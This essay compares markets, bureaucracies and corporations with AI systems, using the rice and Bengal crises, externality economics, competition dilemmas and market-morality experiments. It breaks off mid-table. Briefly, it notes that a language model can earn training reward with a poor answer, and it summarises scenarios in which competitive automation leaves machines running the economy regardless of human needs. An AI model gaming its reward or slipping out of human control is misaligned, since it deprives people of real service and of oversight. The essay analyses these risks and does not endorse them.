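# Markets, bureaucracies and corporations as semi-autonomous systems, and how they differ from artificial agents

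## What these systems are and how they came to be compared with AI

Modern societies coordinate millions of strangers mainly through markets, bureaucracies and corporations. These systems make possible work that no small group could manage, but they also produce results, some very harmful, that few or none of the people involved wanted. Writers have compared such systems to machines since the seventeenth century and to thinking machines since about 1950. People who disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) now use the comparison to support opposite conclusions.

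The rice crisis of 2007–08 is an example of a harm that nobody intended. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the world price of a standard grade of Thai rice rose from 335 dollars a tonne to over 1,000, according to Dawe and Slayton, two specialists in the rice trade. The world had not run short of rice, and *The 2007-08 Rice Price Crisis* (2011), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, attributes the surge to government policies and describes market fundamentals as sound. Exporting countries held rice back to keep it cheap at home, importers rushed to secure supplies, and poor people who had to buy their rice suffered. Slayton's *Rice Crisis Forensics* (2009) calls the crisis in the world market an "unintended result" of what the governments of India, Vietnam and the Philippines did.

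A semi-autonomous social system is an arrangement of people, rules and incentives whose results no single member decides, and which continues as members are replaced. It is only semi-autonomous because it acts through people. The officials who signed the export bans of 2008 and the crews who loaded the ships could have given reasons for what they did, but nobody could have given reasons for the price of 1,000 dollars, because nobody had chosen it. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export restrictions and price insulation during commodity price booms*, compare governments that shielded their domestic prices to a crowd standing up in a stadium to get a better view, which helps only as long as the others stay seated. In the World Bank version of the paper, they estimate that this shielding caused 45 percent of the rise in rice prices over 2006–08, a large share for an effect that no government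 was aiming at. A new trade minister in any one of these countries would probably have faced the same pressures and done much the same.

### Markets, bureaucracies and corporations

A market is a set of exchanges in which people buy and sell at prices that usually no one sets for the market as a whole. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, gives the example of car batteries. A battery manufacturer needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined, and a carmaker needs to know only what the battery manufacturer charges. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a complex economy depends on more practical knowledge than any one brain could hold. A price is a lossy summary of that knowledge, which discards detail so that many people can act on it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and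 the statistician Cosma Shalizi call this a coarse-graining. The discarded detail may include things a buyer would care about, such as conditions at the mine.

A bureaucracy, whether in government or a private firm, is an organisation of offices that outlast the people who hold them. Its staff deal with cases by applying written rules and general categories. Farrell draws on the social scientist James Scott, who described how national officials, over centuries, replaced detailed local knowledge with abstractions that made citizens "legible", so that the officials could see and tax them. A category such as "self-employed" is also a lossy summary. It lets a clerk treat thousands of people alike without knowing their full circumstances, which makes her decisions less arbitrary, but some of those people will fit the category badly.

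A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single actor. In a talk in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross quoted the eighteenth-century legal writer Stewart Kyd, who defined it as many individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession" and a capacity to act in several respects as an individual. In Britain, founding one took a royal charter or an act of Parliament until the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let people register a company for a fee. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, notes that this legal status lets a corporation own property, sign contracts and sue, and lets others sue or prosecute it. Unlike a market, a corporation has a board of directors, and an outsider who wants to know who decided something will often find a person who did. But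 in a large firm, colleagues, investors and internal rules had already narrowed that person's options, and a successor will inherit most of the same constraints.

A state combines all of these. Ministries and tax offices are bureaucracies, company law creates corporations, courts enforce the contracts that markets depend on, and officials intervene in markets, as they did in 2008. Elections add democracy, which Farrell also counts among these systems, with opinion polls as its imperfect summaries of what the public wants.

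### Ordered harm and emergent harm

People also use institutions to do harm on purpose. When a ruler orders officials to seize a minority's property, registers and a chain of command let them carry out the order widely, but the harm starts with a decision that a different ruler might not have made. Emergent harm comes from how the institution is arranged. The people in it respond to their own duties and incentives, and their combined actions cause the damage. As a rough test, harm is emergent if it would probably still happen with other people of ordinary decency in the same posts and under the same pressures.

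Many real cases are mixed. Scott wrote about "high modernism", in which leaders and bureaucrats imposed a radically simplified vision on a society, sometimes with horrific harm to people, as Farrell notes. They ordered the plan, but at least some of the suffering came from what its categories left out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions human trafficking as an industry sustained by human demand. This case is mixed in a different way, because traffickers act deliberately but none of them decides how large the trade becomes.

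People can still be at fault for an emergent harm. The subtitle of Slayton's paper, for example, describes Asian governments as "carelessly" setting the rice market on fire. The distinction matters more for the remedy. Removing the person who gave the order may end an ordered harm, but ending an emergent one usually requires changing people's incentives or expectations. The rice crisis began to ease this way. Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer knew that Japan was storing about a million and a half tons of rice, imported from the United States under trade rules, which it could not re-export without American consent. They lobbied for a deal that would let Japan sell rice to the Philippines, and both governments agreed in mid-May 2008. KBIA (2011), an American public radio station, reported that the announcement alone was enough to start the price falling. This suggests that fear of shortage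 had been holding the price up, though other factors may also have contributed to the fall that month.

Researchers who study the dangers of AI make a similar distinction. Kulveit and colleagues separate deliberate misuse, such as using AI to carry out a cyberattack, from harmful actions that an autonomous system takes on its own.

### Terms from the study of AI

An artificial agent is a software system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out toward a goal with limited human direction. A simple example is a program that receives the instruction "get me to Lisbon by Friday for under 300 euros", then searches for flights, compares them and pays for one. The standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Kuipers quotes, defines an agent more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators.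 A thermostat fits this definition, and on Kuipers's reading so does a corporation. Some of the disagreement over whether institutions resemble AI arises because some writers use "agent" in the narrow sense and others in the broad one.

Optimisation is a process that keeps pushing the world toward a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not anything in it represents those outcomes as a goal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), gives the example of evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness. Faster hares escape more foxes and leave more young, so hares become faster without any plan for a fast hare. A chess program also optimises, but its code contains an explicit way of scoring positions. The essay also describes capitalism as optimising for money and politics as optimising for electability, and neither claim requires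 that a market or a party system want anything.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it is meant to serve want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to both AI and societal systems, and measure it by whether a system satisfies what humans want. This measure suits a market, which may satisfy people without pursuing anything. In their example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, together ensure that a person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee. To that extent, the economy is aligned with the coffee drinker. They add that the coffee supply chain has the usual problems of real markets, and that a system can be aligned in this sense without being ethical or just.

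A proxy measure is a quantity that people track and reward in place of the thing they want. A school board that wants children to learn may reward teachers for exam scores, which gives teachers a reason to drill old exam papers even when another lesson would teach more. Training AI systems also involves proxy measures. A large language model is a statistical model that predicts text, based on an enormous body of human writing. Many developers adjust such models by reinforcement learning, which Farrell describes as repeated interaction with human or automated trainers who reward appropriate responses. The reward is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a model can earn it with an answer that isn't good.

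### From Hobbes to the present debate

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes began his theory of the state with clockwork. He asked why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not be said to have an artificial life. He then described the state as "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people had made for their own protection. Magistrates and other officers were its joints. Reward and punishment were its nerves, because they moved each member to do his duty, and civil war was its death. Hobbes's artificial man is not a semi-autonomous system in the sense given above, because its soul, the sovereign, makes the decisions. But his vocabulary left some room for that idea. Bhorat, in a conference paper on Hobbes's use of automata, finds that the word "automaton" carried a sense of things happening by chance or spontaneously, as well as of things that move themselves.

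Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought the comparison into the computer age in his popular 1950 book on the subject. He was responding to a 1948 article in *Le Monde* by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, who imagined a machine that would govern by gathering information on production and markets and calculating how people were likely to behave. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, but he feared that some people would use it to increase their power over the rest, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He considered any organisation that used people as "cogs and levers and rods" to be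 a machine.

Wiener illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. He argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is just as literal, and that one that can learn need not decide as its owners would have. AI researchers now call a similar problem misalignment. In the same passage, Wiener applied his argument to offices and firms.

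The recent history of the comparison starts with essays and blog posts. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi proposed that the "Singularity", the moment at which, in some forecasts, machine intelligence escapes human understanding, had already happened in the industrial revolution. In his account, markets and modern bureaucracies were the vast, inhuman information-processing systems that people expected from the future. He said these systems had a "drive" to expand but not a "purpose", which he thought too human a word. Kuipers, who did not share this reservation, argued two years later that large corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. In December 2017, two science-fiction writers brought the idea to a wide public within days of each other. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, suggested that technology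 executives who dread a ruthless superintelligence are describing their own companies, and Stross told an audience of hackers in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs. Alexander replied to Chiang the next month, granting that both capitalism and a hypothetical superintelligence optimise relentlessly but denying that this made smart computers less worrying.

After chatbots arrived, Farrell and Shalizi reversed the comparison in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). They argued that large language models resemble markets and bureaucracies because all of them condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Shalizi noted one difference in *On Shoggothim* (2023): a language model takes in the products of human intelligence, whereas a market or a state runs on human beings. Kulveit and colleagues based their argument on institutions' dependence on people, and asked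 whether institutions would go on serving people once machines did the work. The question is still in dispute, and *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises their scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

This history has produced three positions. Kuipers, Chiang and Stross hold, with varying seriousness, that institutions are already a kind of AI. Alexander holds that AI differs from institutions in the ways that matter, even if both are optimisation processes. Farrell and Shalizi hold that AI is another social technology, a means of reorganising relations among people, and that neither AI nor the older systems are agents.

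## How markets cause harm that no buyer or seller chose

A market looks the least like a decision-maker of the systems that writers have compared with AI, because no one in it is responsible for the overall result. The harm a market does usually emerges from the combined choices of many buyers and sellers, through the same mechanism that produces its benefits.

### How a price coordinates strangers

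Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains the mechanism with the example of tin. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. In either case, buyers want more tin at the old price than sellers can supply, so the price rises. The manager of a canning factory on another continent sees only the higher price, not its cause, but the price gives her a reason to make thinner cans or switch to glass. Glass then becomes scarcer too, so other users of glass economise, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for glass. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful of them know why.

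Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market" although none of its members surveys the whole field. Each person knows a small part, the parts overlap, and prices pass information from one person to the next. He thought the result resembled what a single mind might have chosen if it had all the information. Much of that information concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and officials lose it when they combine unlike things in statistics.

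A small example shows in what sense this is optimisation. Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make, and demand for it is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy at that price. The keenest buyer would pay almost 100, and each further buyer would pay 1 less. If sellers make only 60 units, the next buyer would pay about 40 for something that costs 20, so somebody can profit by making more. If sellers make 90, they have to drop the price to 10 to sell them all, and they lose money until some sellers cut back. Whether output starts too low or too high, it moves towards 80 units, where the price equals the cost of 20.

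At 80 units, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what production cost adds up to 3,200 (half of 80 × 80), and no other quantity gives a larger total. Nobody aims at 80 or calculates the 3,200. Buyers want a bargain and sellers want a profit, but their trading still pushes output towards this one quantity. That is enough to call the process optimisation, whether or not a market could also count as an agent.

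Hayek called the price mechanism a "marvel" and credited it with making the modern division of labour possible. He argued that nobody had designed a replacement that left people as free to choose their work and use what they knew. This is a strong reason not to judge markets by their harms alone. But his argument covers only what buyers and sellers know and have a reason to act on. If a factory's smoke makes the neighbours ill and the owner pays nothing for it, the price of the product does not reflect the illness.

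### Costs that prices leave out

Suppose each unit in the example also does 30 of damage to people who neither make it nor buy it. This is an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not party to it. The sellers do not pay the 30, so the price stays at 20 and output stays at 80. Including the damage, each unit costs 50, and only the first 50 units are worth that much to buyers. Each of the remaining 30 units is worth less than its full cost. The shortfall grows evenly from 0 to 30 at the 80th unit, which is worth 20 to its buyer, so the net loss is half of 30 × 30, or 450.

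No buyer or seller chose this loss. Replacing them with kinder people would do little to prevent it, because a seller who volunteered to pay for the damage would have to charge 50 while competitors charged 20.

The classic remedy, which economists associate with Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, is a tax equal to the damage. A tax of 30 raises the sellers' cost to 50, the price rises to 50, and buyers take 50 units. The government has to know the size of the damage, but not who wants the product or why, because the buyers who value it least stop buying on their own. The table compares this tax with no tax and with a tax of 60. Sellers only cover their costs in each case, so the net benefit is the buyers' gain plus the tax revenue, minus the damage.

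| | No tax | Tax of 30 | Tax of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price buyers pay | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Units sold | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Buyers' gain | 3,200 | 1,250 | 200 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Damage to outsiders | 2,400 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Net benefit | 800 | 1,250 | 800 |

The tax of 30 leaves 1,500 of damage in place because the remaining units are worth more to buyers than their full cost, including the smoke damage. Buyers are 1,950 worse off and outsiders only 900 better off, so the tax produces an overall gain only if the 1,500 of revenue is counted. Unless the government spends that money on something buyers value, they have good reason to vote against the tax, even though it does more good than harm. A tax of 60 prevents so many worthwhile purchases that it is no better than no tax.

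### Coase on bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase objected to treating the polluter as the only source of the problem. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that stopping the smoke would harm the factory, and argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He also argued that the people involved might settle the matter without a tax. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him 3 dollars. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to 3 dollars not to keep the steer, so he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he will keep it only if it earns more than its other costs plus 3 dollars. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, though the rule affects who pays whom.

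Bargaining can also lead to remedies that a tax on the polluter would not. Suppose the farmer makes a profit of $2 on a field where the cattle do $3 worth of damage, and the rancher must pay for the damage. The rancher can offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, which makes each of them 50 cents better off.

In the factory example, the outsiders could offer money for a cut from 80 units to 50, which would create a net gain of 450 to share. But arranging the deal would be costly. If the 2,400 of damage falls on 2,400 people, each loses 1, and few would spend an afternoon negotiating over that. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", and he thought government regulation particularly likely to help with smoke because it affects so many people. But he added that regulation also has costs, that officials are fallible and face political pressure, and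 that doing nothing will sometimes be cheapest. His argument therefore doesn't show that bargaining will remove the unchosen harm when the victims are numerous and scattered. The best response depends on how large the damage is and how well the government would handle it.

### Measuring the damage from air pollution

In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated the damage caused by pollution from American industry in 2002. They modeled how six pollutants spread from about 10,000 sources and affect health, crops, buildings and views. They added one ton of one pollutant at one source and recorded how much the modeled national damage rose. Repeating this for every source and pollutant gave 60,000 figures, each in effect the price that the market was missing for a ton of that pollutant from that source. They multiplied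 each price by the actual emissions and added up the results for each industry. The total for all industries was $184 billion. This excludes pollution from households, whose cars and light trucks alone caused another $37 billion in damage.

The researchers compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs it buys other than labor, land and capital. The damage was clearly larger in seven industries. Most of the damage consists of early deaths, so the results depend heavily on the dollar value the researchers assign to each death. Their main estimates start from $6 million and give less weight to the deaths of older people, who have fewer years left. The last column below uses $2 million instead.

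| Industry | Damage (billion dollars) | Damage ÷ value added | Same ratio, at 2 million dollars a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31 |
| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.13 | 1.77 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.51 | 0.53 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.48 |

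At the lower figure, only three industries still have ratios above 1. Other assumptions raise the estimates. The ratio for coal-fired power rises to 4.8 if fine particles are as deadly as one rival health study found, and to 5.6 if every death counts equally regardless of age. The ranking of the industries hardly changes, so the study is better evidence about which industries do the most uncounted damage than about the exact amounts. The ratios exclude carbon dioxide. Including it would raise the coal ratio from 2.2 to 2.8 on the study's central estimate of climate damage.

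A ratio above 1 does not mean that the country would be better off without the industry. Prices would change if firms had to pay for the damage, and sewage treatment may be worth more to people than the fees they pay for it. Muller and colleagues take the coal result as a sign that the plants were emitting too much. The federal government already ran a cap-and-trade programme for sulphur dioxide, the pollutant behind most of the coal damage. Such programmes limit total emissions and let firms trade permits to emit, which puts a price on pollution much as a tax does. But the researchers judged the cap far too high, since a permit cost less than the damage from a ton of emissions at most plants. They estimated that an efficient cap would reduce the damage by roughly 30 billion dollars a year. Muller later applied the same method to 2005 and 2008.

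### Wants without money behind them

Even perfect corrective taxes would not ensure that a product goes to the people who want it most. The demand curve in the example ranks buyers by what they would pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as on how badly they want the product. If the product is food, a starving man with 15 to spend gets nothing at a price of 20, while a richer person buys some for her dog. This happens even though the price includes every cost and the total of 3,200 is as large as it can be.

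In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine on this point. He observed that starvation means some people do not have enough food, which can happen even when there is enough to go round. He used the term "exchange entitlement" for all the alternative bundles of goods a person could get in exchange for what he owns, including his labour. A person faces starvation if none of those bundles contains enough food and nobody gives him any.

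A person's exchange entitlement, the food he can get in exchange for his labour or goods, can collapse without a fall in the harvest. He may lose his job, or other people may grow richer and buy more food, which drives up its price. When the price rises, a farm worker on a fixed money wage goes hungry, while a share-cropper who may be just as poor can eat his share of the rice crop. Sen argued that social security, rather than high average incomes, kept countries such as Britain free of famine despite high unemployment.

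### The Bengal famine of 1943

Sen's best-known case is the famine in Bengal, then part of British India, which killed two to three million people according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Japan had taken Rangoon in 1942 and cut off the supply of Burmese rice, while up to a million workers in Calcutta produced goods for the war. Ó Gráda (2010) reports in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that the price of rice in the city doubled from 10 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in November 1942 to 20 rupees five months later. It later reached 40 rupees on the black market and 80 in parts of east Bengal.

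Sen attributed the 1943 Bengal famine to the distribution of food rather than a fall in its supply. *Professor Sen's version*, a critique of his work, summarizes his calculation that Bengal had at least 11 percent more food in 1943 than in 1941, a year without famine. He argued that wartime inflation had raised the incomes of some groups, who ate more and left little for the rest, and that speculation played a large part in turning a small shortfall into a disastrous one.

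Critics have attacked both halves of this account. According to *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, if a tenth of the population had gone from eating 14 ounces of cereals a day to 17, total demand would have grown by only 1.8 percent. That looks far too small to explain the famine, but a small increase in demand can raise the price of a staple food considerably, because people cut back on other things first.

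Officials who blamed the Bengal famine on hoarding by speculators found very little hoarded grain when they searched for it. In June 1943 thirty thousand temporary workers helped local committees search the countryside, and in August 2,850 officers visited some 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. A confidential government memorandum put stocks in the rural districts at just over 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus. *The Bengal Famine* describes the officials' main strategy as releasing grain in Calcutta to frighten hoarders into selling. Ó Gráda adds that if merchants had been hiding large amounts of rice, its release after the good harvest of late 1943 should have pushed prices lower than they went.

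He concludes from such evidence that the shortage was real. By his figures, even a normal harvest gave less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man, so a modest shortfall could be deadly. But nobody had done a sample survey of Bengal's rice crop before the famine, and the true size of the 1942 harvest will probably never be known.

The empty storehouses are evidence against Sen's claim that there was enough food. They weaken his theory less, because he accepted that a poor harvest can cause starvation by raising prices. Even then, he argued, people starve because they can no longer obtain food with what they have. This helps to explain why the authorities' "priority classes" in Calcutta fared better than landless labourers in the villages. Sen's broader claim in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981), that famines often occur without any significant fall in food per head, could still hold,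 though Bengal now looks like a doubtful example. The cause matters for relief because the two explanations have different policy implications, as Daoud (2018) notes in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*. Cash can save people who are too poor to buy available food, but where food is short it may only raise prices further, and more food has to be brought in.

In 1943, governments made it harder to bring more rice into Bengal. Other Indian provinces restricted food exports, much as rice-exporting countries did in 2008. In June, rice cost about 30 rupees a maund in one Bengal market and about 6 in Larkana, in the province of Sind, a gap that would ordinarily have sent traders to Larkana to buy. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice over a year, but only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months. Officials had also requisitioned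 and destroyed boats to keep them from the Japanese, and many fishermen and boatmen lost their living as a result. When the authorities imposed a maximum price in August, dealers who could not buy rice that cheaply stopped selling it. In September, the war cabinet in London decided that it could not spare ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

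## How competition selects for harmful conduct

In 1943, an Indian province that kept selling rice to Bengal risked shortages at home and could not be sure that other provinces would share the burden. Competitors often face a similar problem, because restraint puts them at a disadvantage and achieves little unless others show it too. Competition can also spread harmful conduct when nobody considers what rivals will do, because less scrupulous firms grow faster. The two processes often occur together, but they work at different speeds and call for different remedies.

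### When restraint pays only if others join in

Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, call the basic case the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither talked than if both did. Two fleets that share a fishing ground can face the same problem. Each cell in the table shows the first fleet's yearly profit in millions, followed by the second fleet's.

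| | Second fleet holds back | Second fleet fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| First fleet holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| First fleet fishes hard | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two fleets fish the same waters, and each can fish hard or hold back. If the second fleet holds back, the first earns 8 by fishing hard and 6 by holding back. If the second fishes hard, the first earns 3 by fishing hard and 1 by holding back. The first fleet does better by fishing hard in both cases, and so does the second, so they end up with 3 each when they could have had 6 each by holding back. The owners may understand this, but a promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem unless they have some reason to keep it.

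Until 1977, much of the cod fishing ground off Newfoundland lay in international waters, and a captain who left cod to breed was mostly leaving them for other countries' trawlers. The yearly catch of northern cod rose to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell below 200,000 within a decade. Canada extended its control to 200 miles from the coast in 1977, which ended most of the foreign fishing. But it set its own fleet's quotas too high, partly because government scientists overestimated the stock, and it had to close the fishery in 1992. Competition between countries therefore explains the first collapse better than the one that led to the closure.

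### When the less scrupulous grow faster

Selection occurs when the members of a population that gain more resources come to make up more of it. The economist Armen Alchian applied this idea to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms can't know in advance which decision will be the most profitable, but that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended.

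Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this, although no traveller planned it. In Alchian's business example, wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the industry as a whole shifts towards using less labour.

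Alchian's argument extends to harmful conduct, though he was not writing about it. If skipping safety checks saves money and brings no penalty, firms that skip them will tend to grow, even if their managers have never thought about what competitors do. But in his account a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, so a scrupulous firm can last if it covers its costs. Firms can also survive by luck, which Alchian illustrated with a borrowed example. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence that its conduct, good or bad, kept it going.

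An example shows how fast selection can be. Suppose scrupulous firms hold half of a market and grow 4 percent a year, while less scrupulous firms hold the other half and grow 6 percent. After 30 years, the scrupulous firms are 1.04³⁰ = 3.24 times their original size and the others are 1.06³⁰ = 5.74 times theirs. The less scrupulous firms then hold 5.74 ÷ (3.24 + 5.74), or about 64 percent, of the market. They would reach 75 percent after about 58 years and 90 percent after about 115.

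Selection of this kind is slow. After a generation at a steady disadvantage, the scrupulous firms have more than tripled in size and still hold over a third of the market. In that time, a legislature could ban the harmful practice or customers could find out about it. Most of the original managers will have retired, and selection depends on firms keeping the same habits when their managers change. A wider gap in growth rates would make selection faster. With rates of 4 and 24 percent, the less scrupulous group would reach 90 percent of the market in under 13 years, but few industries have gaps that wide for long.

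When a harmful practice spreads through an industry in a few years, imitation is more likely to be the main cause than differences in how fast firms grow. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, such as a conventional markup, often without knowing whether it caused the success. Suppose that scrupulous and unscrupulous firms grow at the same rate, but each year a tenth of the remaining scrupulous firms copy the unscrupulous ones. The scrupulous firms' share would fall from half the market to about 2 percent in 30 years.

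Whether harm comes from the dilemma or from selection affects who is likely to support a rule against it. Both fishing fleets would gain from a rule that bound them equally, because each would earn 6 instead of 3. The fast-growing firms in the selection example already benefit from current conditions and will probably oppose a new rule. The two cases also differ when only one competitor is persuaded to behave better, because a fleet that holds back alone loses money at once, while a firm that reforms alone may only grow more slowly and can set an example for decades.

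### Alexander's "Moloch"

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) collects cases of both kinds. Its title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it, and answers "Moloch". He does not think Moloch exists, but he finds the image useful because imagining the system as an agent makes it obvious how unlike an agent it is.

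He argues that, in general, competitors can often get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Their rivals must then do the same or fall behind, and eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if all of them pollute, they all earn nothing. If every farm instead uses a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

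But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he gains $299 however many others have done the same. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, which is less than when everyone filtered, and the 600 farms that still filter earn $300 each. A voluntary pact doesn't help for long, because a farmer earns the most by being the only one who stays out of it.

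The essay groups the fish farmers' problem with situations that work differently. In one, every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. If all the citizens agreed to stop at once, none would have a reason to start again, whereas the fish farmers would have a reason to break such an agreement and so need enforcement too. In another example, rats multiply on an island until food runs short, and selection does the harm. Rats that spend time on art leave fewer young than rats that don't, and no rat has to work out the consequences. "Moloch" is a memorable name for what these cases share, but a reformer can't use it to choose a remedy.

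Alexander acknowledges that competition has not yet destroyed everything people value. He credits spare resources, physical limits on exploitation, the fact that firms often compete by pleasing customers, and people's ability to coordinate. He expects only coordination to last as technology improves. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, calls him too pessimistic. It suggests that he assumes people are 100 percent selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish.

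In the lake example, suppose a farmer values each dollar of other people's profit at 5 cents. His waste costs the other farmers $999, which he counts as a loss of about $50, far less than the $299 he gains. To keep his filter on without a pact, he would have to value their profits at about 30 cents on the dollar. A little unselfishness could still help if it made enough farmers willing to watch for cheats and pay for enforcement.

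### Critch on outcomes that survive replacement

The AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) explains more precisely how a result can persist without anyone in charge of it. Critch calls a process "robust" if it tends to continue when someone interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" if different participants can carry out the same steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch notes that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member not to go.

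The dangerous examples are fictional. In one, companies must automate or fall behind, until machines run the economy regardless of human needs. Critch tells several versions of this story, with managers losing their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. In a second story, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and a false alarm starts a war, whether a computer launches the weapons or officers do so under standing orders.

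Critch explains this stability as the result of a control loop, a feedback process that corrects departures from a course. If one company automates slowly, competitors take its business, so production as a whole keeps moving towards automation. He advises against treating such processes as agents. He also thinks some of them are good, such as the practices that keep unusually reliable organisations safe. He recommends giving each participant strong preferences against harming people, while also reducing the competitive pressure or making the participants' dealings more cooperative.

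An outcome can persist when any one participant is replaced, for either of the reasons in this section. In the fishing dilemma, a new owner faces the same profits as the old one and will probably make the same choice. Under selection, a new owner may behave quite differently, but his firm will then lose ground to others. Both explanations require the pressure to persist, and Critch's stories assume that it does. In one version, countries with strict regulations either loosen them or decline in importance. The stories show that this result is possible, but not how often real governments give in.

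### Does competition make people less moral?

Neither process requires competition to change anyone's values, but some experimenters have tested whether it does. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013) and run in Bonn with 787 participants, Falk and Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy but left over from research, and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and cared for the mice that participants saved.

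In one condition of an experiment by Falk and Szech, each person chose alone between 10 euros and the life of a mouse, and 46 percent took the money. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 percent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. The conditions differed little when the choice was not a moral one, and Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

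Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results could support the opposite conclusion. A shopper deciding whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and does not bargain. On this view, the people choosing alone were the ones in a typical market, and they behaved more morally. The share of mice that died was also nearly the same, 46 percent when people chose alone and 48 percent when pairs bargained, because a deal needed two willing people. The experiment also changed several things at once, including the number of people responsible and the number of rounds.

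Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of market interaction from the effect of repetition. Participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants bargained in pairs over the split. Others decided alone which splits to accept, while a passive partner received the rest. Some did this once and others ten times. The table gives the share of participants willing to take 10 francs or less in place of the donation.

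| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

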